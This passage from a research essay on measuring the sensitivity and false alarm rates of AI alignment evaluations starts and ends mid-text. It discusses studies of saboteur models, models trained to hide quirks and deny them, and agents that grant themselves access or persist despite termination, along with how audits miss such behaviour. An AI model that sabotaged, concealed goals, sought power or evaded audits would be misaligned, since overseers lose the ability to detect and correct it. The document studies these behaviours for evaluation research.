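where AUC is the area under the ROC curve and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. A d′ of 1 gives an area of 0.76. Perception researchers often define their threshold at this level. By that convention the worked example would have a detection threshold of about 2%, well below its 80% threshold of 6.6%. The lower figure doesn't mean that the evaluation is usable at 2%, where the chosen cut-off catches only 17.5% of models.

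The ROC area is also the share of correct answers in a forced choice, where an observer sees two stimuli and must pick the one with the signal. An evaluator could give the judge two sets of transcripts, one from a model organism and one from its zero-dose control, and ask which model is sycophantic. The judge then can't gain by saying yes to everything. *Beacon* (2025) uses forced choices to measure sycophancy itself, which it treats as a bias in the tested model's decisions.

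The assumption of equal spread often fails. In the worked example, the number of flags has a standard deviation of 1.4 for clean models and 2.4 for models with 5% sycophancy. A more general measure, d_a, divides the difference between the averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. Here d_a is 2.2, and using it in place of d′ in the formula gives an ROC area of 0.94, which matches the exact value. The d′ of 2.5 from the six-flag cut-off gives 0.96.

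In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated correct answers from wrong ones. The study used three small language models answering factual questions, and found unequal spreads for correct and wrong answers in all 42 conditions. At one temperature setting, Mistral had a higher d_a than Llama (1.97 against 1.39) but a lower ROC area (0.71 against 0.77). If the normal model fitted well, those values of d_a would imply areas of 0.92 and 0.84. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a depends on how the analysis groups the scores, while the ROC area hardly does. When an evaluation produces scores, computing the ROC area directly is better than inferring it from d′.

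The area under the ROC curve does not show where the cut-off is set. Cacioli points out that two models with the same area can have very different criteria and need different remedies. Evaluators who report the area therefore also have to report α and D(x) at the cut-off they use.

### Low false alarm rates

Most of an ROC curve lies at false alarm rates too high for practical use. If a developer has to investigate every report, performance at a false alarm rate of 40% is irrelevant, yet it counts as much toward the area under the curve as performance at 1%.

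Suppose one evaluation gives half of all misbehaving models a higher score than any clean model, and scores the other half the same way it scores clean models. A second evaluation has normally distributed scores with a d′ of 0.95. Both have an ROC area of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about half of the misbehaving models and the second catches 8.5%.

A partial area covers only the acceptable part of the curve. Dividing it by the width of that part gives the average detection probability there. The table compares it with the full ROC area for the worked example.

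| Intensity x | Detection with six flags (α = 1.5%) | Full ROC area | Average detection for α up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.65 | 9% |
| 2% | 17.5% | 0.77 | 20% |
| 5% | 62.3% | 0.94 | 63% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 0.997 | 96% |

An evaluation with no power would score 0.5 in the third column and 2.5% in the fourth. At an intensity of 5%, the evaluation misses more than a third of the models at acceptable false alarm rates, even though its ROC area is 0.94. The partial area is therefore better for deciding whether to use an evaluation, but estimating it requires many more controls than the 40 in the invented experiment.

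### Slope, and other meanings of the term

Someone from educational testing would read "discriminative power" as a statement about slope. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams, often describes a question by the curve

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty and a the slope. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which applies such curves to AI systems, labels a "discrimination (steepness)". For a sensitivity curve, the model's intensity takes the place of ability, and the evaluation takes the place of the question.

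A steep curve separates test-takers sharply only if their ability is near the question's difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adds that a flatter curve is informative over a wider range but separates them less sharply. Measured by slope, the step at 20% has infinite discrimination and the flat line at 60% has zero, although their areas are equal. Slope is the right measure for an evaluation that has to enforce a limit, for example by passing models below 5% and stopping those above 8%. But it doesn't show where the curve rises, so an evaluation that detects nothing until half of all responses are sycophantic can still have excellent discrimination.

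Researchers who evaluate search engines use "discriminative power" in another sense. They run many search systems on the same queries, compare them in pairs, and calculate the share of pairs with a statistically significant difference on a quality measure. A measure with high discriminative power in this sense separates systems even if all of them are good. The worked example would do poorly by this standard on similar models, since it can rarely distinguish 10% sycophancy from 5%.

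"Discriminative power" can refer to an area, a slope or a share of pairs, so an evaluator who uses the term has to say which. The phrase "average detection probability from 0 to 50% at α = 1.5%" is clumsier but unambiguous.

### Weighting the intensities

Every area under a sensitivity curve gives some weight to each intensity. A linear axis weights all intensities equally, and a logarithmic axis weights them in proportion to 1/x. An auditor can choose the weights openly instead:

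A_w = ∫ w(x)·D(x) dx,

where w(x) describes how plausible each intensity is for a model that has the behaviour, and the weights add up to 1. A_w is then the probability that the evaluation catches such a model.

If sycophantic models have rates of sycophancy spread evenly between 0 and 50%, the evaluation in the worked example catches 91% of them. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 50%, it catches 43%. After a negative result, an auditor who started with a 20% suspicion that a model is sycophantic should lower it to about 2% in the first case, but only to about 13% in the second.

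The weights can also include harm. If people use both equally, a model that flatters in half its responses produces 500 times as many bad responses as one that flatters in 0.1% of them. Multiplying the logarithmic weights 1/x by x makes them equal again. With models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 50%, the evaluation catches only 43% of the sycophantic models, but those models produce 91% of the sycophantic responses. Whether that is good enough depends on the behaviour. The share of responses may be what matters for mild flattery, but a single instance of sabotage may be serious.

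The weighting w is hard to justify. Rates measured in earlier models are a natural starting point, but they probably include too few faint cases, because they come from models whose misbehaviour someone noticed. An auditor can try several plausible weightings and report the lowest result.

### When one number is enough

Reporting only the area does little harm if the curves being compared don't cross. In the worked example, the version with no false positives and a cut-off of one flag has the higher curve at every intensity above about 0.02%. Any reasonable weighting favours that version, so a table of areas would rank the versions correctly. When curves cross, as the step and the flat line do, the ranking depends on the weights, and an evaluator who reports only the area chooses those weights for the reader.

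A single number is also defensible when a decision depends on one probability. An auditor who needs the chance of missing a sycophantic model can use 1 − A_w, provided the weights and the cut-off were fixed before the results were known. A laboratory that recalibrates the same evaluation after each revision can track the area under the curve over a fixed range at a fixed α, and look at the whole curve when the area changes.

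## What have experiments with planted behaviours found?

Several groups of researchers have planted a behaviour in a model, or a signal in its activations, and recorded how often a test detected it. Each experiment supplies part of a sensitivity curve, but none plots the probability that an alignment evaluation reports a misbehaviour against a separately measured rate of that misbehaviour.

### One strong dose and a baseline

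The simplest design compares a model that has the behaviour with one that lacks it. In December 2025 Gupta and colleagues used it to check their evaluation tool Bloom. They wrote ten system prompts that each gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a quirk, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on. For each quirk, they ran the model in 50 conversations with the prompt and 50 without it, and did this three times. They hid the system prompt from the models that played the user and judged the conversations, because it would have revealed the quirk.

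For nine of the ten quirks, the scores clearly separated the two versions. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. Showing Bloom example transcripts of the quirk beforehand made no noticeable difference.

That is a failure of the model organism more than of the evaluation. The prompt was the dose, and it did not change the intensity of the behaviour, so both versions belong at the same point on the horizontal axis. An evaluation that told them apart would have been reacting to something else. The researchers still needed to read the transcripts, because a judge that wrongly flags ordinary answers as self-promotion would also have produced two similar rates. A mutation score would record nine catches and one miss, but if the researchers read the transcripts correctly,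 Bloom was right to find frequent self-promotion in both models.

The dose needed also depends on how often the baseline model shows the quirk. With 50 conversations per model and a baseline that never shows it, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of separating the two models once the prompted model shows the quirk in about 13% of conversations. If the baseline model already shows it in half of its conversations, the prompted model has to reach about 74% for the same chance. The experiment used only one dose per quirk, apparently a strong one for most, so it can't show how weak a dose could be before the models became hard to tell apart.

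The results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four such models. For the quirk of becoming increasingly peppy, the quirky model and its baseline differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points with the other three. Bloom would need a separate sensitivity curve for each user model.

### A blind audit of five models

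In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release would catch a model that sabotages the company and makes no special effort to hide it.

To make three saboteurs, the researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knows about Anthropic's internal work, told it in a system prompt to sabotage that work, and collected its responses. They then trained copies of the model on these responses without the prompt. Two of the saboteurs were trained on responses to a prompt that asked for subtle sabotage, and the third on responses to one that asked for as much damage as possible. The two benign models in the set were the starting model and a copy of it trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

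Treutlein and colleagues also measured the sabotage separately from the audit, as a sensitivity curve requires. On held-out tasks, a judge found clear sabotage from all three saboteurs and none from the benign models. The two subtle saboteurs were hard to detect outside Anthropic's own work because they sabotaged openly less than 1% of the time on coding tasks from ordinary users.

In the audit, an automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, scored them and wrote a summary report on each model. A human researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to reach a verdict. The researcher was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and put the chance below 50% for each benign model. All five verdicts were correct, but three saboteurs are too few to estimate the detection probability precisely.

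The automated agent did much worse alone. Its report and average scores clearly pointed to the saboteur trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two saboteurs, the agent reported no sabotage and the scores were no higher than the benign models' scores, even though it had collected transcripts in which both models committed sabotage and said they intended to.

### How the average lost the evidence

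The agent's summaries of single transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly. The agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described erratic misbehaviour unrelated to sabotage.

Comparing average scores can easily miss rare sabotage, as an invented example shows. Suppose an audit collects 2,000 transcripts from each model and scores them from 1 to 10, and a benign model averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A second model behaves identically except in 20 transcripts, where it sabotages openly and scores 9. This raises its average by 20 × 7 / 2,000, or 0.07. The difference between two such averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a rise of 0.07 isn't significant at the 5% level. However, anyone who reads the highest-scoring transcripts will find the sabotage within minutes.

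The human auditor did much the same, reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. One useful score measured bizarre behaviour in general, without mentioning sabotage. Counting high scores instead of averaging all the scores would have kept more of the evidence, but the benign models behaved oddly too, so someone still had to distinguish their odd behaviour from sabotage. The same transcripts therefore gave different detection rates under the two decision rules. Anyone reporting a sensitivity curve for the audit has to specify whether the audit includes the person who reads the transcripts.

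### The choice of baseline model

The automated misalignment scores were higher for all five audited models than for the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, presumably as a side effect of the extra training. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the benign models had behaved as well as the production model, the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur.

They would also have flagged the two benign models. A rule of reporting any model that scores significantly above production Sonnet 4.5 would catch all three saboteurs but also produce two false alarms.

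| Decision rule | Saboteurs reported | Benign models reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human auditor with the agent's transcripts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Agent's scores, compared with the benign fine-tuned models | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Agent's scores, compared with production Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The fairer comparison depends on which models the audit will be used on. A new model that Anthropic has prepared for release would probably have few erratic habits, so sabotage would stand out. But a researcher who calibrates the audit on rough experimental models and uses a release-ready model as the baseline will conclude that the audit detected sabotage when it actually detected the experimental models' erratic habits.

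A strict zero-dose control would have been a copy trained on the same kind of coding transcripts, with honest work in place of sabotage. Neither benign model was trained this way.

### False alarms on models with nothing to hide

Two benign models are too few to give a useful false alarm rate. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) come closer to measuring one in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, although their main subject is a way to make secretive models confess. They took 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B from AuditBench, each trained to have a hidden quirk and to deny it, and trained fresh copies of Llama, called students, to imitate these models' answers to everyday requests. The students tended to pick up the quirk faster than the habit of denying it. When asked directly, they confessed in up to 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the original models.

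Prasanna and colleagues tested whether the confessions would help an auditor who doesn't know the quirk. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sets of a model's answers and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. With only three answers to a direct question about the model's goals, the auditor found at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of attempts for the students and 38% for the original models. With 20 answers, the figures were 87% and 80%.

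They also gave the auditor answers from two models without a quirk. One was the untrained Llama. The other was a student that had gone through the whole procedure with a quirk-free teacher, which makes it a proper zero-dose control. The table shows how often the auditor still named a quirk after reading 50 answers.

| Quirk-free model | System prompt | Auditor finds no quirk | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
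| Untrained Llama | Gives the model a fictional identity | 53% | 47% |
| Untrained Llama | Encourages honesty | 49% | 51% |
| Untrained Llama | Forbids the model to deny having a goal | 8% | 92% |
| Student of a quirk-free teacher | Forbids the model to deny having a goal | 18% | 82% |

The results in the last two rows arise because a model that is not allowed to deny having a goal will make one up. The invented goal was usually to maximise user engagement. The prompt that forbids denial also draws the most confessions from models with real quirks, so it looks like the best of the three prompts if only hits are counted.

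With a false alarm rate of 92%, an auditor's report that a model has some hidden quirk is almost no evidence that it has one. Even if the auditor reported a quirk in every model that had one, a report would multiply the odds of a quirk by only 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09. With the first prompt in the table, a report would at most roughly double the odds.

The specific quirk an auditor names is much better evidence than a general finding that the model hides something. A second judge, which knew the 14 quirks, checked the control student's answers for confessions to each of them. Under the most demanding prompt, the rate stayed at or below 1.5% for 12 of the quirks. It reached 16.5% for the other two, emotional bonding with users and self-promotion, which resemble the invented goal of maximising engagement. Students that really had these two quirks confessed to them in 100% and 97% of answers.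 An evaluation's false alarm rate can therefore be far lower for "this model embeds secret messages in its data" than for "this model hides something".

The 16.5% is the highest rate among 35 stages of the control student's training. Prasanna and colleagues also took the highest rate for the quirky students, so the comparison is fair, but the maximum of many noisy measurements overstates a typical one. The untrained Llama confessed to emotional bonding in 9% of its 200 answers. Even if that rate had never changed, the highest rate among 35 independent samples of 200 answers would have been about 13%.

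The false alarm rates in the table come from two models under certain prompts. Each attempt drew on the same 200 answers, four to each of 50 questions. With 50 answers per attempt, every attempt covered all 50 questions and differed only in which of the four answers to each question the auditor saw. A hundred attempts measure the auditor's response to those answers quite precisely, but they can't show how much the rate would vary across other models without quirks.

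### A signal inside the model

None of these experiments varied the dose in steps, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did so at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. One series used secure and insecure code, and the other used correct and subtly incorrect health advice.

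They then tested each model with 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge based on GPT-4o flagged answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The lowest proportion of bad answers they tried that produced signs of misalignment was 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

An internal signal changed at a much lower share of bad answers than the behavioural score did. Wang and colleagues extracted about 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes the model misbehave. After fine-tuning on data with 5% bad answers (300 of the 6,000), models already had a substantially higher average activation of this feature, while the behavioural evaluation still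 scored them 0%.

They propose using such features as an early warning. The evidence is encouraging, but the main text gives no false alarm rate for the rise at 5%. Counting the rise as a detection requires a cut-off for the feature, and calibrating that cut-off requires many zero-dose controls, which here are models fine-tuned only on good answers.

Wang and colleagues trained models on correct answers in each of nine subjects, and the toxic persona feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly in their main comparison. That comparison mostly involved models trained on only bad answers, where the difference is large. Even if nine clean models, one for each subject, all stayed below a cut-off, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate would be 28%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean models with no false alarms.

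The choice of feature also makes an early warning more likely. The researchers chose it partly because its activation was among those that rose most in models trained on bad answers, so it is unsurprising that it responds somewhat to a small share of the same kind of answers. Its activation might indicate that a model was trained on bad answers, whether or not the model will misbehave.

Another of their results favours the feature. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in it than before. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, so the prompts missed a real change that the feature arguably detected.

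The two series also fall short of a sensitivity curve because their horizontal axis shows a dose, the share of bad answers, rather than how often the models misbehaved. The only measure of misbehaviour came from the evaluation that the feature was supposed to outperform. With one response to each of the 44 prompts, a score of 0% would be consistent with a true flag rate as high as 6.6%. The models at the 5% dose may therefore have been slightly misaligned already, in which case the feature detected something real, or they may have been harmless.

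Prasanna and colleagues add a reason to be cautious about internal signals. They applied a tool that puts a model's activations into words to the AuditBench models, after starting each model's answer with a phrase about keeping its secret goal hidden. In models that had learned secrecy through ordinary fine-tuning, the tool named the quirk 32% to 41% of the time. In models that had learned it with a different method, KTO, the tool did so 5% to 6% of the time. Yet the KTO models showed their quirks more often in answers to everyday requests, sometimes in garbled form. An early warning should be stronger in models that misbehave more often, but this signal was weaker in them. Plotting both groups on one curve would make detection appear to fall as misbehaviour rises.

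### A detection map for bias probes

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the most systematic account of how detection depends on both signal strength and the amount of data. It covers social bias and uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, from a model's activations. Auditors usually test such probes on sentences that all contain an explicit marker ("he" or "she"), and the probes then separate the two groups almost perfectly. Hai and Li examine what happens when only some of the sentences contain a marker.

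Let p be the share of texts with a marker, and s the distance between the two groups' activations, measured in standard deviations. The probe's performance is the area under its ROC curve, or the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen text from one group above one from the other. Hai and Li show that the best possible area is

AUC = p²·Φ(s/√2) + 2p(1 − p)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − p)²/2,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers pairs in which both texts carry a marker. The second covers pairs in which only one does, so that the probe has half the distance to work with. In the remaining pairs neither text has a marker and the probe can only guess.

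An auditor has a limited number of texts, so the measured area varies by chance, and a probe that has learned nothing will sometimes score above 0.5. Hai and Li derive the smallest share of marked texts that an audit with n texts can reliably detect:

p ≈ 2.05·(z₁ + z₂) / (s·√n).

Here z₁ and z₂ have the same meaning as in the formula for the minimum detectable misalignment. The constant 2.05 matches a straight-line approximation that works for small s. Hai and Li measured s from about 8 to 40 for obvious markers, and in that range the formula gives thresholds that are too low. For s = 8 and 100 texts, at 80% detection and a 5% false alarm rate, it gives a threshold of about 6% marked texts, while the exact expression for the area gives about 16%.

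The next table shows the whole detection curve for s = 8 and a false alarm rate of 5%, calculated from the exact expression. The calculation assumes equal numbers of texts from the two groups and a probe as good as the theory allows.

| Share of texts with a marker | Detection with 100 texts | Detection with 400 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 49% | 95% |
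| 20% | 93% | over 99.9% |

As the markers become rarer, the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate of 5%. Detecting bias in 10% of audits with 100 texts is therefore only twice the false alarm rate.

Hai and Li report that the boundary between detectable and undetectable signals matched their prediction in six open models, for four kinds of bias. They also ran the complete procedure on data without any signal to measure its actual false alarm rate, a check that alignment evaluators could copy directly. A test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time can exceed that rate in practice if the same texts are used to train and evaluate the probe, or if another step leaks information.

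They conclude that when a probe finds nothing below the threshold, the verdict should be "underpowered", not "unbiased". The horizontal axis is less transferable because it measures how many of the auditor's texts contain a marker, while the model stays the same. A model that represents gender internally isn't necessarily misbehaving, since it needs that information to work out who "she" refers to.

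### Models that report changes to themselves

Researchers have also measured how detection varies with dose in experiments where the model is the detector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when someone alters their activations. The researcher plants a harmless concept such as "dust" and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, so the experiment doesn't evaluate misbehaviour. But it has an adjustable dose, repeated trials and trials without an injection, all of which a sensitivity curve needs.

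Lindsey made a steering vector for each concept by comparing the model's activations when asked to talk about that word with its average activations for other words. The vector was then applied at several strengths while the model answered. At low strengths, the model usually denied noticing anything. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, where it detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. At high strengths, the model talked about the concept without identifying it as injected, or produced garbled text.

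The success rate thus rises with the dose and then falls. Nadaf's persona vector produced the same pattern for a similar reason, since an incoherent answer doesn't count as a success. The S-shaped curves used for fitting never fall, so researchers have to either leave out the doses that damage the model or count incoherence as a separate result.

None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which limits the false alarm rate to about 3%. These trials control for a general habit of saying yes, but not for the possibility that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Victor Godet found such a shift in a smaller model, Mistral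 22B, so each model needs this control.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeats the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 500 concepts. Here a detection counts even if the model names the wrong concept. The table compares three versions of the model.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection strength | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 4 or less | 40% to 42% | 42% |
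| Standard assistant | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Standard assistant | 4 | 38% | 0% |
| Assistant with its tendency to refuse removed | 2 | 64% | 7% |

The first and third rows have nearly the same detection rate. But the untrained version reports an injection equally often when there isn't one, so its answers don't indicate whether an injection occurred, while all of the assistant's reports at strength 4 are correct. Without the last column, the two would look equally sensitive. In the fourth row, removing the tendency to refuse makes the model detect far more injections but also adds a few false alarms. Part of the assistant's low detection rate at strength 2 is therefore due to a bias against answering yes.

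Even the 0% false alarm rate depends on the trial number that begins each question, and it covers only the numbers from 1 to 10. Some higher numbers made the model report thoughts that nobody had injected. "Trial 30", for example, reliably made it report a thought about apples.

### What an average curve hides

The 38% is an average over 500 concepts, with 100 trials for each, and few concepts have a rate close to it. The median is 30%. Gemma detected at least 90% of the injections for 55 concepts and none for 63. It detected garlic in every trial and trees in 97 out of 100, but never detected silk, mirrors or irony.

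The nominal strength was the same for every concept, but the vectors differ in length, with a standard deviation of about a fifth of the average, so a strength of 4 adds more for some concepts than for others. However, further tests in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ruled out length as the explanation for the differences in detection between concepts. Lindsey also found that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for it to detect others.

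This spread changes what an auditor gains from repeating a test. If every concept had a 38% chance of detection, ten trials would detect any given concept more than 99% of the time. With the actual spread, about 13% of concepts would almost always go undetected, however often the auditor repeated the test. Even so, a concept missed in 100 trials could have a true detection rate of up to 3%. In a fitted curve, the 13% would appear as a miss rate.

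An average curve can also have a shape that no single behaviour's curve has. Suppose an evaluation always catches a behaviour above a certain intensity and never below it, and that this limit is 2% for half of the behaviours and 20% for the other half. The average curve jumps to 50% at an intensity of 2%, stays flat, and jumps to 100% at 20%. If a model misbehaves in 10% of its responses, the evaluation is certain to catch half of the behaviours and miss the rest, but an evaluator who sees only the average might conclude that it has an even chance of catching each one.

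Testing each concept only once would not show whether detection rates differ between concepts. One trial for each of the 500 concepts would give about 191 detections if every concept had a 38% chance of being detected, or if about 191 were always detected and the rest never were. Running an evaluation once on each of many model organisms, as advised earlier, is right for estimating the average detection rate. To see how much the rate varies between organisms, researchers have to test at least some of them repeatedly.

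Prasanna and colleagues found a similar spread among planted quirks. After imitating the KTO models, the students confessed to their quirks in at most 7% of answers on average. Four quirks account for most of this figure, with 38% for emotional bonding, 19% for flattery, 13% for concern about animals and 10% for growing peppiness. The other ten average less than 2%. A curve for flattery would therefore be of little use for estimating sensitivity to a quirk such as secret loyalty to a country, even with the same kind of model, training and questions.

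A better test may raise a low detection rate. In the Gemma experiments, training one small vector to encourage accurate reports raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in the training, without adding false alarms. Many of the previously unreported injections must have left some trace that the model could use. When detection levels off at a low rate, researchers therefore have reason to try other questions or methods on the organisms they missed before treating those behaviours as undetectable.

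## How do estimates of the curve go wrong?

Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a fourth. If an evaluation detects a fraction D of all models at some intensity, it catches all n tested models with probability Dⁿ. Setting Dⁿ to 5% gives D = 0.05^(1/n), the lowest detection probability that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

| Model organisms tested, all caught | Lower bound on the detection probability |
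|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

To claim 90% detection at one intensity, an evaluator therefore needs to catch 29 models out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if one is missed. Fitting a curve can reduce the number of models needed at each intensity because each estimate also uses results from neighbouring intensities, but this works only if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

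The count has to include organisms that an evaluator might be tempted to drop. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to show four kinds of misbehaviour, then tested whether consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, made the misbehaviour better or worse. They excluded runs in which the fine-tuning had failed to induce the misbehaviour, and dropped a fifth kind because fewer than 20% of 25 attempts had worked. That makes sense for their question, since no treatment can reduce a misbehaviour that isn't there. In a calibration, the same step is safe only if the evaluator uses a separate measurement of x to identify the failed organisms. If the evaluator uses the evaluation under test instead, every miss is excluded as a failed organism and the detection rate is always 100%.

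### Many responses from few models

Suppose researchers estimate the judge's hit rate s from 500 sycophantic responses, 100 from each of five model organisms. If the judge detects 90% of them and the responses are independent, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points. But the judge may detect one organism's style of flattery nearly every time and often miss another's, so responses from the same organism tend to be detected or missed together.

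Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's results on two responses from the same model, and m the number of responses per model. The variance of the estimate is then larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 500 responses give about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 8.7 points. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. Here it means the hit rate varies across organisms with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

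Collecting more responses from the same five organisms barely helps. A sample with 1,000 responses from each is worth just under 50 independent responses, and the upper limit is 5 / 0.1 = 50. Ten responses from each of 50 organisms, the same total of 500, would be worth about 263.

Training runs from the same base model can also be correlated. Africa and Mani report that consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. They compare this with the 50% expected if the training had no systematic effect, and find that chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10 billion times. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they come from only seven base models, and results differed between base models. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in organisms made from the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B, and fell by 0.2 points in those made from the version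 trained to follow instructions. If ρ were 0.1 within each base model, the 174 runs would provide as much information as about 43 independent runs, and chance would produce the result about once in 1,000 times. This would still support their conclusion, but much less strongly.

### Uncertainty about the judge

The correction for judge errors relies on estimates of the flag rate q, the hit rate s and the false positive rate f, marked here with hats:

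x̂ = (q̂ − f̂) / (ŝ − f̂).

Each of the three has its own sampling error. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, use a standard error that combines them. In the notation used here it is

SE(x̂) = √[ q̂(1 − q̂)/n + (1 − x̂)²·f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀ + x̂²·ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ ] / (ŝ − f̂),

where n is the number of responses in the evaluation, m₀ the number of harmless responses that people have labelled, and m₁ the number of labelled responses that show the behaviour.

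Only the first term shrinks as the evaluation collects more responses. At low intensities the third term is tiny because x̂² is tiny, so the second term limits how faint a misbehaviour the evaluation can detect. An evaluator who believes f is 2% when it is 2.6% will see an excess of flags in every clean model, and collecting more responses will make the excess look more convincing.

Adding the second term to the earlier approximation for the detection threshold gives

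x ≈ (z₁ + z₂)·√[ f(1 − f)·(1/n + 1/m₀) ] / (s − f).

The table shows the result for the judge in the worked example, with a 2% false alarm rate and 80% detection.

| Labelled harmless responses m₀ | Threshold with n = 1,000 | Threshold with n = 10,000 | Threshold with unlimited n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| 50,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With 500 labels, the threshold can't fall below about 2.1%, no matter how many responses the evaluator collects. Using 100 times as many labels lowers this floor by a factor of ten.

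Labelling 50,000 responses by hand is rarely possible. A good zero-dose control provides labels without anyone reading the transcripts, because the control model never shows the behaviour and every flag on it is therefore a false positive. This works only if the judge has the same false positive rate on the control and on the model under test. A difference of half a percentage point between the two rates shifts x̂ by almost 0.6 points, and this error cannot be detected by increasing the sample size.

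Having people check the flags may be better still. A clean model in the worked example produces about 200 flags in 10,000 responses, so a person can read all of them and discard most of the false ones. The relevant false positive rate is then the combined rate for the judge and the person, which can be close to zero. Checking flags doesn't catch the judge's misses, which are among the roughly 9,800 unflagged responses that nobody read.

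### A hit rate from flagged cases

Azarm and colleagues followed this procedure, and their study shows how hard it is to estimate the hit rate from a few labels. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux system and gave them 2,800 tasks in total. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for power-seeking, such as a model granting itself access its task didn't require. It flagged 51 tasks. Two annotators read all 51 and confirmed 40.

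The annotators also read 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, then some more, and found no power-seeking in any of them. Azarm and colleagues therefore treated all 2,749 unflagged tasks as free of power-seeking. That gives a false positive rate of 11 / 2,760, or 0.4%, and a hit rate of 40 / 40, or 100%. The correction lowers the rate of power-seeking from 1.8% of tasks to 1.4%.

The false positive rate is well supported, but the hit rate is not. Finding no power-seeking in 51 unflagged tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 5.7% among all unflagged tasks, or about 157 tasks. At that rate, the judge would have caught only 40 of 197 cases, a hit rate of 20%, and the true rate of power-seeking would be 7%. The additional tasks tighten this bound, but to show that the hit rate is at least 90%, the annotators would have to read about 1,240 unflagged tasks without finding a miss.

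The standard error does not reflect this. When ŝ is exactly 1, the term ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ is zero, so the formula assumes the hit rate is known. Azarm and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations.

They also ran a positive control, in which they explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can detect blatant power-seeking by one model under one set of instructions, but researchers still need labelled examples of subtle power-seeking, which a judge is most likely to miss. They could collect these by writing subtle instances into ordinary transcripts, or by having people read the transcripts that the judge scored just below its cut-off.

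Using a single f for all models can also mislead. The judge flagged about 24 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 400 tasks, and the shared correction lowers that model's rate from 6.0% to 5.6%. But Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the flagged behaviour to hallucination, because the model tended to start on tasks that nobody had yet given it. If all 11 false positives had come from this model, its rate would be 13 / 400, or about 3.3%, and the other models' rates would need no correction.

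### Drift between sessions

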